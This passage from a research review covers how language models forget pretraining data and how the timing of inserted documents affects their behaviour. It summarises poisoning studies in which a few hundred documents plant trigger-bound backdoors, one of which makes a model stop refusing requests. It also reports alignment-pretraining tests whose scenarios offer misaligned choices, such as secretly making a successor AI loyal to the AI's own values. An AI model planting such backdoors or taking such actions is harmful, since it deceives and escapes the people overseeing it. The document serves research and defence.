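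In the Hubble timing runs, by contrast, texts confined to the last quarter were retained more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. Both results can be correct, because random placement produces only mild clusters. The chance that all 12 copies of a question land in the last quarter is about 1 in 17 million. Evenly spaced copies may therefore be retained better than copies shifted slightly towards the end, but not better than copies that all come late.

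### Later evidence on contamination

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment in their single training run, which covered about seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Both gains are smaller than those in the original experiment at eight times the Chinchilla amount. The 19-point gain is still large, so a long run does not remove the effect of heavy repetition if the copies keep appearing until the end of training.

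The Hubble runs extended the finding to personal details, book passages and a model with 8 billion parameters. However, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, which limits the finding. Bordt and colleagues restrict their conclusions to exact copies of test questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### A behaviour that 250 documents can teach

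Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied models that write normally until a trigger string appears in the prompt, then produce nonsense. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and inserted, at random points, 100, 250 or 500 documents that teach this behaviour. They trained each configuration three times.

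The behaviour appeared at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the corpus, it would have risen about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Models of different sizes also acquired the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of documents, so the result is not only due to final scores reaching a ceiling.

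Most of this range is weak evidence about dilution in a fixed model, because the larger models were trained on the larger corpora. The test questions of Bordt and colleagues also kept their effect when model and corpus grew together. Souly and colleagues made a more direct comparison by also training their models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The number of documents again determined success, but the size of the corpus varied only fourfold.

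The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was then trained further from its checkpoints to switch from English to German after the trigger. This training lasted 300 steps, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data teaching the behaviour, and success again depended on the number of examples seen. Each example was less effective when batches contained a very high share of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. In another test, checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 learned the behaviour about equally fast at the same learning rate.

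Continued training on ordinary text weakened the behaviour slowly. In the checkpoint from step 142,000, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Chang and colleagues found for facts. Three ways of distributing the examples all produced nearly perfect success at first, but the behaviour then faded at different speeds, and Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from these three cases.

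The order of the data clearly mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. Examples of this behavior worked best when spread over the whole run. When they came at the beginning, 100,000 further examples of harmless requests reduced the success rate almost to zero. When they came at the end, they worked with a constant learning rate if there were at least 100 of them, but not when the rate fell linearly to a very low value. A near-constant number of documents is therefore not guaranteed to work at every position. In the pretraining runs from scratch, the documents were scattered throughout, so the model always saw some of them late.

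Bordt and Pawelczyk also obtained behaviour tied to a trigger in pretraining, but they used far more inserted text, about 0.1 per cent of all tokens. Their result confirms that a model can learn such behaviour alongside other inserted material, but it does not show that a few hundred documents are enough.

### Does the trigger's rarity protect the behaviour?

Trigger-bound behaviour may persist partly because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so later training seldom corrects what the model has learned to do after it. The behaviour's slow decline under continued training fits this explanation. But rarity alone can't explain why the behaviour persists, since models forget invented facts, random canaries and test questions, which are also absent from later text.

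Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resembled the trigger. Right after training on the poisoned examples, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German for these too. This mistake disappeared quickly during continued training, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The similar strings are presumably as rare in ordinary text as the trigger, so the model can't have unlearned the mistake by training on them. Ordinary text seems to have corrected a general tendency to change language after odd words, with less effect on the specific association between the trigger and German.

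In another experiment, Souly and colleagues took models that had learned to answer in German after the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the success rate below 30 per cent, and in Pythia 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. Later training can therefore overwrite the behaviour without mentioning the trigger, provided it trains the model not to give the response. The evidence agrees better with a weaker version of the original explanation, that most web text does little to remove a response the model produces only after the trigger.

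Repetition may account for much of the rest. The 250 documents differ in wording, but they all contain the same simple rule, so the model trains on that rule 250 times. In the Hubble models, 256 copies of an ordinary book passage were also enough for almost perfect detection, even with the smaller model and the larger corpus. Separating the two explanations would require training one model on equal numbers of documents for a trigger-bound rule and an ordinary fact, and varying how often the trigger appears in the surrounding text.

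## Does a forgotten document leave anything behind?

A forgotten document often leaves a trace, at least for a while. Researchers have recovered texts that a model seemed to have lost, used a model's internal activity to identify which material it was trained on first, and found that models relearn forgotten facts slightly faster than they learn new ones. But most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and some of it lacks the control needed to show that the forgotten document caused the trace. Nobody appears to have tested whether a document forgotten during a full pretraining run is easier to relearn.

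People who call a document forgotten may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the model can no longer produce the text, and a failed recitation test supports only this claim. A stronger claim is that nobody can detect from the model that the text was in its training data. The strongest is that the weights are the same as if the model had never seen the text.

Comparing two sets of weights can't settle the strongest claim. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) points out that two runs with the same data, order and starting weights can still produce different models, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. Comparing models that saw a document with models that didn't is more useful if it looks for systematic differences, including in how they respond to further training. The attacker in Jagielski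 and colleagues' work who replays all of training makes such a comparison.

### Texts that reappear without being seen again

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked texts that appeared only once in a model's training. They used Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model between steps 10,000 and 43,000, and Amber-7B, another open model with a published data order. They chose texts that are hard to compress, since a model can continue a simple pattern without having memorized it. The training data were deduplicated, and they repeated their main analysis without any sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text.

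They prompted each model with 32 tokens of the original and compared its continuation with the next 64. They scored the continuation by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to make it match the original. Unlike an exact-match test, this score hardly changes when the model gets one word wrong.

Between checkpoints, the distances for individual texts rose as often as they fell, and the average showed no trend. Models sometimes reproduced a text that they had failed to reproduce thousands of steps earlier, as Leybzon and Kervadec also saw in OLMo. The flat average is weaker evidence of lasting memory than it seems, because the models had never memorized most of these texts. The measurements also start at step 10,000, when the fast part of the forgetting may already have been over.

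Duan and colleagues then tested whether the weights could hold a text that the model was unable to produce. They selected texts whose distance was above 50 at step 10,000 but fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation. The noise recovered the texts about as well as the later training had.

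Adding random noise to the model's weights didn't recover texts that the model had seen but never memorized, or texts it had not yet seen, even in 200 tries. Duan and colleagues also couldn't recover the memorized texts that later training had hidden by sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures, which randomizes the choice of words but not the weights. They conclude that later training acts on a memorized text like random noise, which can hide the text and also uncover it.

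These texts were forgotten only in the sense that the model did not produce them. The model's loss on the hidden texts was much lower than on the others, so anyone who had the text could detect the trace without adding noise.

The controls answer the objection that enough noise will eventually produce anything, but they leave a selection problem. Duan and colleagues chose the hidden texts because the model later reproduced them, but did not choose the control texts this way. The model may be able to nearly work out the hidden texts from similar ones. Two of the printed examples are an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel and a website's disclaimer. Such text recurs with small changes, and a search for 30 identical tokens can miss these variants. Better controls would be texts that the model reproduces before training on them.

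### Later text that brings an earlier one back

Borkar and colleagues studied a case where the later training data clearly matter. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched the output for the addresses.

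The model produced some addresses soon after training on them, failed to produce them at a later checkpoint, and then produced them again. It produced others for the first time long after training on them, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorization. This accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed.

To test whether these addresses would have become extractable anyway, the researchers restarted training from the point where the model had just trained on an address, using fresh data, seven times for each of four addresses. On average, the address became extractable in only 36 per cent of the reruns, so further training alone was usually not enough.

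The effect depended on the content of the later data. Across 30 checkpoints, the researchers counted 177 cases of assisted memorization. When they removed the later training text that contained the names in those addresses and repeated that stretch of training, the model reproduced only 10 of the addresses.

The later text therefore mattered, but these experiments don't show how much the earlier text contributed, because every model in them had already trained on the addresses. They lack a comparison with a model that trained on the later text but never on the address. When an address combines a common first name, a surname and a company domain, a model can learn those parts from other text. A better prompt might also have elicited an address that 25,000 random prompts did not, so that address may not have been forgotten even in the weakest sense.

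Borkar and colleagues also trained new models on the same passages, including more addresses each time. The model trained on all the addresses produced more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. Whether a model produces a text thus depends partly on what else is in its training data.

### A record of the order of training

A document can also leave a detectable trace that contains none of its text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) asked whether a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt) depend on when the model learned about the prompt's subject.

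Researchers took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so the model couldn't use what it knew from pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each group in turn, with five passes through each group's data. Then they asked a new kind of question about every alias, such as what it means, and recorded the model's activations.

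In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations of the six groups lay on a straight line in the order of training. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell aliases of the first group from those of the last. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time on aliases it had not been trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

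The groups had equal amounts of training, so the number of exposures can't explain the order. But when one group got 15 passes instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end of the line. A single pass through five times as many different examples gave the same probe accuracy, so repeating the same examples was not necessary. Retraining on an earlier group as a seventh stage moved that group to the most recent position, which suggests that the line reflects the latest exposure more than the first.

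Familiarity is harder to rule out, because a line drawn from names absent from the training data to names included in it also put the six groups in the right order. The probe might therefore measure how familiar a name is to the model, which would fade with time. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected early and late names with matching distributions of six activation statistics, and separately of seven output statistics that reflect the model's confidence. At most positions in the prompt, the probe did about as well with these names as with a random selection of the same size. Measures based on sampled continuations explained a few percentage points. The probe may still be detecting degrees of familiarity, but none of the simple measures of familiarity accounts for the result.

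After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probe still separated the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy. But this signal concerned names. When the researchers included every name in both of two stages and varied only which questions appeared in each stage, a probe identified a particular question's stage only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed that signal entirely. The evidence for a lasting trace is therefore much weaker for single documents than for subjects that appeared many times in training.

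The model had seen each name about 20 times, and the six stages together took only about 2,500 steps. In a pretraining run, far more steps follow an early document. The direction was similar in independent fine-tuning runs, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that it already exists in pretrained models, but they did not use it to recover the order of any pretraining data.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. After extra fine-tuning, the model could report the stage of an unfamiliar alias with 80 per cent accuracy, so it can access the information. The researchers don't claim that it does so in ordinary use, and the fine-tuning may have created the connection between the trace and the answer.

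### Are forgotten texts easier to relearn?

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people can't recall. If someone relearns a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one, the difference is called savings. In language models, savings can test the strongest claim about forgetting, that a forgotten document leaves nothing behind, because two models can give the same answers now and still respond differently to the same further training. Relearning itself teaches the text, so rapid recovery is evidence of savings only if the model learns a comparable new text more slowly.

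In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) made this comparison with invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the fact. Others saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but never together, and a third set learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the models on about 3,000 other facts. After 100 steps of this, Zhou trained them on the correct fact and measured the gain in its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer among eight candidates.

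On average over early points in relearning, models that had once learned the fact gained 0.177 more, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.2. Models that had learned a wrong element showed no advantage over those that had learned none, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. Learning a new fact took roughly four updates, and relearning took about 0.7 fewer, a reduction of 18 per cent. After 16 updates the advantage was nearly gone.

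The facts were only partly forgotten, however. When relearning began, the models that had learned them were still ahead by about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the measured savings. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for this lead, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolation. Zhou tried to make the models forget more completely, but the only method that nearly eliminated the lead also ruined the models. The experiment is therefore evidence of savings for facts that have become harder to retrieve, but not for facts that have vanished from the model's answers.

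Speech recognition models can forget a language almost completely. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, imitating children adopted from abroad. After 4,000 updates on French, a model that had started with German predicted German text with 25.9 per cent accuracy, hardly better than the 25.4 per cent it reached with scrambled input. Yet models with this history relearned their first language 14 per cent faster than models without it. They also had an advantage over models that had started with a related language. Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never trained on the first language.

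The ability to relearn forgotten material quickly may also fade. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the data before this deterioration, but relearning was much less effective afterwards.

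Luo and colleagues studied the cause in models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned with half its rules deleted. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules but could interpret them for far longer. The researchers attribute the eventual loss of this ability to random differences between batches. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the updates point in random directions, it moves only in proportion to η√t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time until the model stops using a rule, but quadruple the time until it can no longer interpret it. Their results at three learning rates fit this pattern.

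Weight decay can shorten the second period. The AdamW timescale is based on a span of 1/(ηλ) steps, and if that span is shorter than the time random movement takes to erase the representations, they disappear after roughly that many steps. A language or a grammar is also much more to learn than a document. French made up about half of the small model's original training data, so its traces may last far longer than those of a few inserted pages.

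The existing insertion experiments on pretraining documents cannot replace a savings test. Chang and colleagues repeated their invented passages every 100 steps. Their fitted line implies that the model still retained more than half of each gain at that point. The Hubble model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining would suit a savings test well. An experimenter could briefly train it on texts that had appeared 256 times and on texts that had never appeared, then compare how quickly it learns each group. The two groups should be about equally difficult because the number of copies of each text was assigned randomly.

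Even if such a test found savings, they would mainly help a developer who planned to train the model on the documents again. Until then, a model with savings alone behaves like one that was never trained on them. Whether early exposure makes a skill taught later more durable is a separate question about post-training.

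## What do the forgetting curves predict for documents that describe a trait?

A trait-describing document is a text that says or shows how an AI or a character behaves, which a developer inserts to shape the model's own conduct. It could be a news report about an AI that admitted a mistake, or a short story in which one does. If models forget such documents the way they forget canaries, documents seen only early in pretraining should have almost no effect on the finished base model. But the forgetting curves come from random strings, invented facts, book passages and test questions. Applying them to traits requires four assumptions:

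1. The model stores a described trait the way it stores a canary.
2. The rest of the corpus neither supports nor contradicts the trait.
3. When loss or recall tests no longer detect the documents, the model's behaviour has also returned to what it was.
4. The doses are similar.

None of these assumptions holds fully. The assumption of a neutral corpus is the least plausible and matters most, because ordinary text can maintain or remove a trait long after the last inserted document.

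### One message in many wordings

A canary is a single string, but someone who wants to teach a trait usually writes many different documents, so the model may train on the same message thousands of times even if it sees each text only once. The model can forget the exact wording without much harm as long as it retains what the documents have in common.

The closest comparison in the forgetting curves comes from Chang and colleagues, who found that composed facts mostly faded more slowly than copied sentences. Extending the lines for the 500-billion-token checkpoint by another 100 billion tokens would leave 13 per cent of the gain on composed facts learned from paraphrases, but less than 1 per cent of the gain on sentences learned from identical copies.

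This difference delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The line for the composed facts reaches zero after 759 billion tokens, and large commercial runs use trillions. The advantage was also missing at the latest checkpoint, where composed facts faded slightly faster than copied sentences after training on paraphrases. A composed fact also concerns only one invented subject, whereas a trait is a general pattern that the model has to apply in situations the documents never mention.

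### Later text that supports or contradicts the trait

Ordinary web text won't repeat a random number, but it contains a lot about honesty, caution and how AI systems behave. If the inserted documents describe an AI that admits its mistakes, a later article about a chatbot that apologised supports that description, and a novel about a deceitful computer contradicts it.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how such evidence determines whether a model keeps a rule it has learned. (Grokking is the sudden onset of generalization long after a model has fitted its training data.) They trained models with 11.5 million parameters for 4,400 steps and tested them on openings such as "Sue cried because". A model that follows the rule assigns a higher probability to *she* than to *he* as the next word. This conflicts with a general tendency to predict *he*, which is more common in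 the corpus overall. Openings such as "Tom cried because" serve as a control, since the rule and the general tendency both favor *he*.

In one run on web text, the model got 94 per cent of the conflict sentences right by step 925 but almost none by step 3,500. The mix of training data had not changed, and the model still got every control sentence right. It could still continue such sentences with a pronoun, but its tendency to write *he* had displaced the rule. Weight decay can't have erased the rule, because the web runs used none.

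The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which *she* usually follows a girl's name. It survived in none of the nine runs on web text, although one came close. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar edited the evidence inside TinyStories, changing *she* to *he* after girls' names. When supporting and contradicting cases were about equal, none of three models met the criterion for having lost the rule, but only one still followed it reliably. When Li and Sreedhar changed every case, all three models lost the rule.

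They repeated this with a second rule, that *an* comes before a vowel. The table shows the accuracies, each averaged over three models, when they changed some of these uses of *an* to *a*.

| Uses of *an* changed to *a* | Supporting cases per contradicting case | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
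| All | 0 | 0% |

The models' accuracy on unrelated grammar rules stayed within five percentage points of its original level, so the edit did not damage the models generally. Performance on both rules became unreliable near the point where support and contradiction balance. But Li and Sreedhar could not predict that point from counts of the original corpora. They registered two predictions about it before looking at the counts, and both failed.

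Restoring a rule was much harder than removing it. The researchers added documents that pair girls' names with *she* and boys' names with *he* to the web corpus, at up to three times the density of such evidence in TinyStories. None of the densities they tried restored the rule in any model.

They also varied when the dose arrived, so this work comes closest to a placement experiment on a general rule. When the full dose arrived only in the first 2,400 steps, three models finished with accuracies of 17, 36 and 66 per cent. The model that finished at 66 per cent had reached 100 per cent while the documents were still arriving, then fell back after they stopped. A dose given only after step 2,800 also failed in all three models.

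The forgetting curves predict the decline after the early dose, though that decline was observed in only one model. The failure of the late dose is harder to reconcile with the curves. The injected documents used different names from the test, so the late dose may have failed because the model learned the pattern only for the injected names. The learning rate was also falling from step 3,080 onwards.

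These results may not hold for traits in larger models. In the public Pythia models, the pronoun rule appeared early at every size tested, then collapsed in the smaller models but persisted in those with 410 million parameters or more. A large model may be able to keep both a common habit and a rarer rule that overrides it. Nobody has tested the same edits to the evidence on a larger model.

If a trait behaves like these rules, its fate depends on the balance of evidence after the inserted documents end. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages that support a trait and 50,000 that contradict it, evenly distributed, and a developer adds 20,000 supporting documents. The number of supporting passages per contradicting one is then:

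| Placement of the 20,000 documents | First tenth | Middle of the run | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Evenly over the run | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Last tenth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Only late placement leaves supporting passages in the majority when training ends. If the background favoured the trait by 50,000 to 10,000 instead, the ratio of supporting to opposing passages would never fall below 5, and the model would probably acquire the trait wherever the documents were placed, or even without them. An experimenter who finds that the effect of an early dose lasted should therefore check whether a model trained on the same corpus without that dose also shows the trait.

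### Memorized chats and unrecognized characters

A model can memorize a text almost word for word and still fail to connect it with the character it portrays. The Hubble suite tests this with Personachat, a dataset of chats between pairs of people playing characters. Each character is described in a few sentences, for example as someone who dances well and hates country music. Wei and colleagues gave one speaker in each chat a random username, such as FloodBassoon371, and inserted the chat into the training data without the description.

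The models memorized the chats, but they did little better than guessing when they had to choose the right description for a username from ten candidates. In the reverse task, choosing the username for a description, the best score was 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens achieved this score for chats with 64 copies.

How the researchers score the two tasks probably explains part of the gap. In the first, they compare the probabilities of ten descriptions after the same username, and some descriptions are more probable than others whoever is speaking. In the second, they compare the probability of one description after ten usernames, so how probable the description is in general doesn't affect the result. The models seem to have learned a weak link between speaker and character that only the second task is sensitive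 enough to detect.

Stronger memorization didn't help the models describe the character either. The more strongly a model had memorized the chats, the lower the probability it assigned to the descriptions, especially at 1 billion parameters. Presumably it had learned which words follow a username in the chat, where usernames aren't followed by lists of personal characteristics. A developer can't assume that a model that recites a document has also learned the trait the document illustrates.

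The Hubble timing models are poorly suited to testing whether knowledge of a character lasts longer than the chat itself. They have only 1 billion parameters, and even the larger model made the connection in only about a third of cases.

A model could score perfectly on this test without behaving like the character. The test measures recall of somebody else's traits, whereas trait-describing documents are meant to change the model's own behaviour. That requires the model to apply the trait to its own responses as well as learn it, so good recall is weak evidence of changed behaviour.

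Loss can also fail to reveal forgetting. Li and Sreedhar's models lost the pronoun rule without visibly changing the overall loss curve, because the rule affects very few tokens. A developer who monitors only average loss could miss the disappearance of a trait for the same reason.

Behavioural tests that force a choice can make a partial change look complete. At the end of the full-length web runs, the average log probability of *she* was 0.52 below that of *he*, which gives *she* about 37 per cent of the probability shared by the two pronouns (exp(−0.52) ≈ 0.59, and 0.59/1.59 ≈ 0.37). A test that records only the more probable word counts this as a failure, although *she* would still appear in more than a third of these choices if they were sampled from the model. The frequency of a behaviour in sampled responses is therefore a better measure of how much of a trait remains.

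### Doses far outside the measured range

If trait-describing documents made up 1 per cent of a 500-billion-token run, they would total 5 billion tokens, or 5 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, all with a similar message. That is more than 60 times the number of tokens in all the Hubble insertions, which cover thousands of unrelated texts.

Whether a very large early dose lasts longer than a small one depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. Suppose the large dose produces ten times the initial gain, and the trait stays visible while the remaining gain is above a fixed level. Under the straight line in log time for copied sentences, no gain is left after about 25,000 steps, however large it was at first. Under the matching power law, the remaining gain halves with every tenfold increase in time, so a gain ten times as large stays visible about 2,000 times as long. This example exaggerates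 the benefit of adding documents, because a model that already assigns a message high probability learns less from the next document. Still, extrapolating from small doses cannot rule out a lasting effect of a very large early one.

The evidence gives little reason to rely on such an effect. In the Hubble runs, 256 copies in the first quarter of training were not enough to preserve a text. Li and Sreedhar used a much heavier early dose, with *she* following a girl's name about once every 330 tokens for more than half the run. The one model that had learned the rule still lost it. Their model was tiny and its background text favoured the opposite pattern, so the result may not hold for a large model trained on a neutral corpus.

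Very high doses of exact copies can also harm the model. Wei and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2022), who found that performance can drop significantly when more than 3 per cent of the training data is repeated. Varying the documents is one way to avoid this, and it is another reason the curves for canaries may not apply directly.

### The same dose at four placements

The weights that the optimizer implicitly assigns to documents at different points in training give a rough idea of how much placement matters. In the run from the earlier worked example, with a linearly falling learning rate and an AdamW timescale of 0.1, a developer could insert the same number of documents in a narrow window around the 10, 70 or 95 per cent point, or spread them evenly over the run. The table shows the weight of each placement relative to even spreading, using three versions of the formula from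 Bergsma and colleagues.

| Placement | AdamW coefficient alone | p = 1, m = 1 | p = 0.5, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 70% of the run | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 95% of the run | 0.50 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| Evenly distributed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every version, the dose at 10 per cent has by far the lowest weight, and the dose at 70 per cent has about twice the weight of the even distribution. The result for the 95 per cent point again differs between versions.

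These figures also assume that every document is equally informative, whatever the model has already learned, and they ignore support or contradiction from other text. They further assume that a batch's weight in predicting the model's loss on that batch also applies to a behaviour the batch describes. The formula predicts positions better than amounts, so the order of the placements is more reliable than the ratios, though a different learning rate schedule could change the order too.

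With the same weights, if documents are spread evenly through the run, the second half accounts for 72, 84 or 94 per cent of the total weight, depending on the version. Starting the documents at the halfway point, at the same density, would therefore halve their number and reduce the effect by 6 to 28 per cent, while stopping them there would reduce it by 72 to 94 per cent.

### Four predictions for the base model

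*The effect of documents inserted only early will fade unless later text supports the trait.* This should hold most clearly for unusual traits that ordinary text contradicts. Traits that the rest of the corpus already supports are a poor test, because the model could show them without retaining anything from the inserted documents. If the effect of early documents about an unusual trait clearly persisted through a long stretch of neutral text, either the comparison with canaries would be wrong or there would have been enough documents to change the outcome.

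*Documents inserted late will have the strongest effect on the base model.* If the learning rate decays to zero, "late" means the last third of the run, excluding the final steps. Li and Sreedhar's late dose failed, which is a reason for caution, especially if the test situations differ from those in the documents. The prediction covers only the base model, since post-training adds further updates and may support or contradict the trait.

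*Adding an early dose to an equal late dose should not reduce the effect.* In the three versions of the weights, a dose at 10 per cent of training adds between about 0.1 and 8 per cent to the effect of an equal dose at 70 per cent, a gain that may be too small to measure. The early dose would do harm only if its updates pushed the model's parameters in a direction that had become wrong by the end of training, which is possible in Bergsma and colleagues' account, or if the documents displaced other useful text. This prediction assumes that the late dose stays fixed. If a developer instead moves half of the late documents to the beginning, the effect should fall by nearly half.

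*Seeing the documents until the end of training matters more than when they first appear.* Two models that see them at the same density until the end should behave similarly, even if one started seeing them much earlier. If one model sees the documents only in the first half of training and another sees the same number only in the second half, the first should show the trait much less.

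## What happened when trait-describing documents were placed at different stages?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that trait-describing documents changed base models most when they came last in training, but that after post-training, models trained on them throughout the run usually behaved best. Nobody appears to have inserted such documents early in pretraining and then stopped, so the main prediction of the forgetting curves, that the effect of early documents fades, is still untested for traits.

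### Models that read about good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model adopts the behaviour its training data attribute to AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For midtraining, they raised the learning rate again, lengthened the passages the models read at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and added higher-quality text. They also included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so the models would know the later test's format.

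That test consists of 4,174 short scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or take the misaligned action and make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned actions are meant to be tempting, because they would help an AI pursue almost any goal. The researchers tell the model that it is an AI and record how often it picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that include both orders of the options.

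They based 2,671 of the questions on articles, blog posts and podcasts. For each of these questions, several language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents are research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and total about 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. The other 1,503 questions come from textbook chapters and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents weren't written for.

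When documents about aligned AIs made up about 1 per cent of the tokens in both phases, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions. The same amount of text about misaligned AIs raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent on the article questions and left it at 40 per cent on the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. This model chose the misaligned action in 31 per cent of the article questions, 14 percentage points less often than the model trained on the full corpus. Ordinary text about AI therefore seems to make models more likely to choose the misaligned options, although the filter also removed many documents on other technical subjects. The rest of the corpus apparently contradicts the documents about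 aligned AIs, and forgetting should be clearest when there is such a contradiction.

The documents closely resemble the test. In a side experiment, long fictional stories with admirable AI characters worked far less well. The researchers suggest that this is because many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't generalize from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. The documents about aligned AIs also had little effect on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness. The models may have learned how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma more than they learned a general character.

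### The same documents at three stages

Tice and colleagues also trained some models with the documents only in midtraining, and others with the documents only in a short phase of continued pretraining after midtraining. The midtraining-only models start from the same pretrained checkpoint as the model trained without inserted documents, and get the same midtraining data as the models trained on the documents throughout. Continued pretraining adds 1 billion tokens, half from inserted documents and half replayed from midtraining. The table gives the percentage of base models' choices that were misaligned.

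| When the model read the documents | Inserted tokens | Aligned AIs, article questions | Aligned AIs, textbook questions | Misaligned AIs, article questions | Misaligned AIs, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 5.9 | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 4.3 | 67.2 | 59.8 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 73.5 | 67.9 |

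The later the documents start, the further the base model moves toward the traits they describe, even though the models given them throughout were trained on eleven times as many. This matches the prediction that late documents affect a base model most.

The two late placements differed in density as well as timing. The documents made up 1 per cent of midtraining, which lasted about 11,900 steps, and 50 per cent of continued pretraining, which lasted about 240. In both phases the learning rate rose to 0.000225 and then fell to zero along a cosine curve, so the average learning rate for the documents was about the same. The stronger effect of continued pretraining could therefore come from the higher concentration of documents, the smaller amount of other text that followed each one, or both.

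The difference between stages is also less consistent than the table suggests. Filtering the corpus reduced misaligned choices to 30.9 per cent without any inserted documents. Adding aligned documents to the filtered corpus lowered the rate to 4.2 per cent when they were inserted throughout training, 2.3 per cent when they were inserted only in midtraining, and 2.8 per cent when they were inserted only in continued pretraining. All three rates are close to zero, which leaves little room for differences between stages.

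### Why did the early documents not add to the late ones?

The more informative comparison is between models trained on the documents throughout and models trained on them only in midtraining. In midtraining, both trained on the same half billion tokens of documents, at the same density and learning rate, but the models trained throughout had also trained on 5 billion tokens of them before midtraining. If the effects simply added up, the models trained throughout should have moved at least as far as those trained only in midtraining.

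The forgetting curves give different estimates of how much the pretraining documents should have contributed. The straight line that Chang and colleagues fitted to copied sentences implies that they would add about a fifth to the effect of the midtraining documents. Using the AdamW coefficients alone, with an assumed weight decay of 0.1, the total would be almost seven times the effect of midtraining alone. Under either calculation, adding the pretraining documents could not make the total smaller than the effect of midtraining alone.

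Yet it was 3 points smaller for documents about aligned AIs and 16 points smaller for documents about misaligned AIs. On the textbook questions, the gap for documents about misaligned AIs was 20 points.

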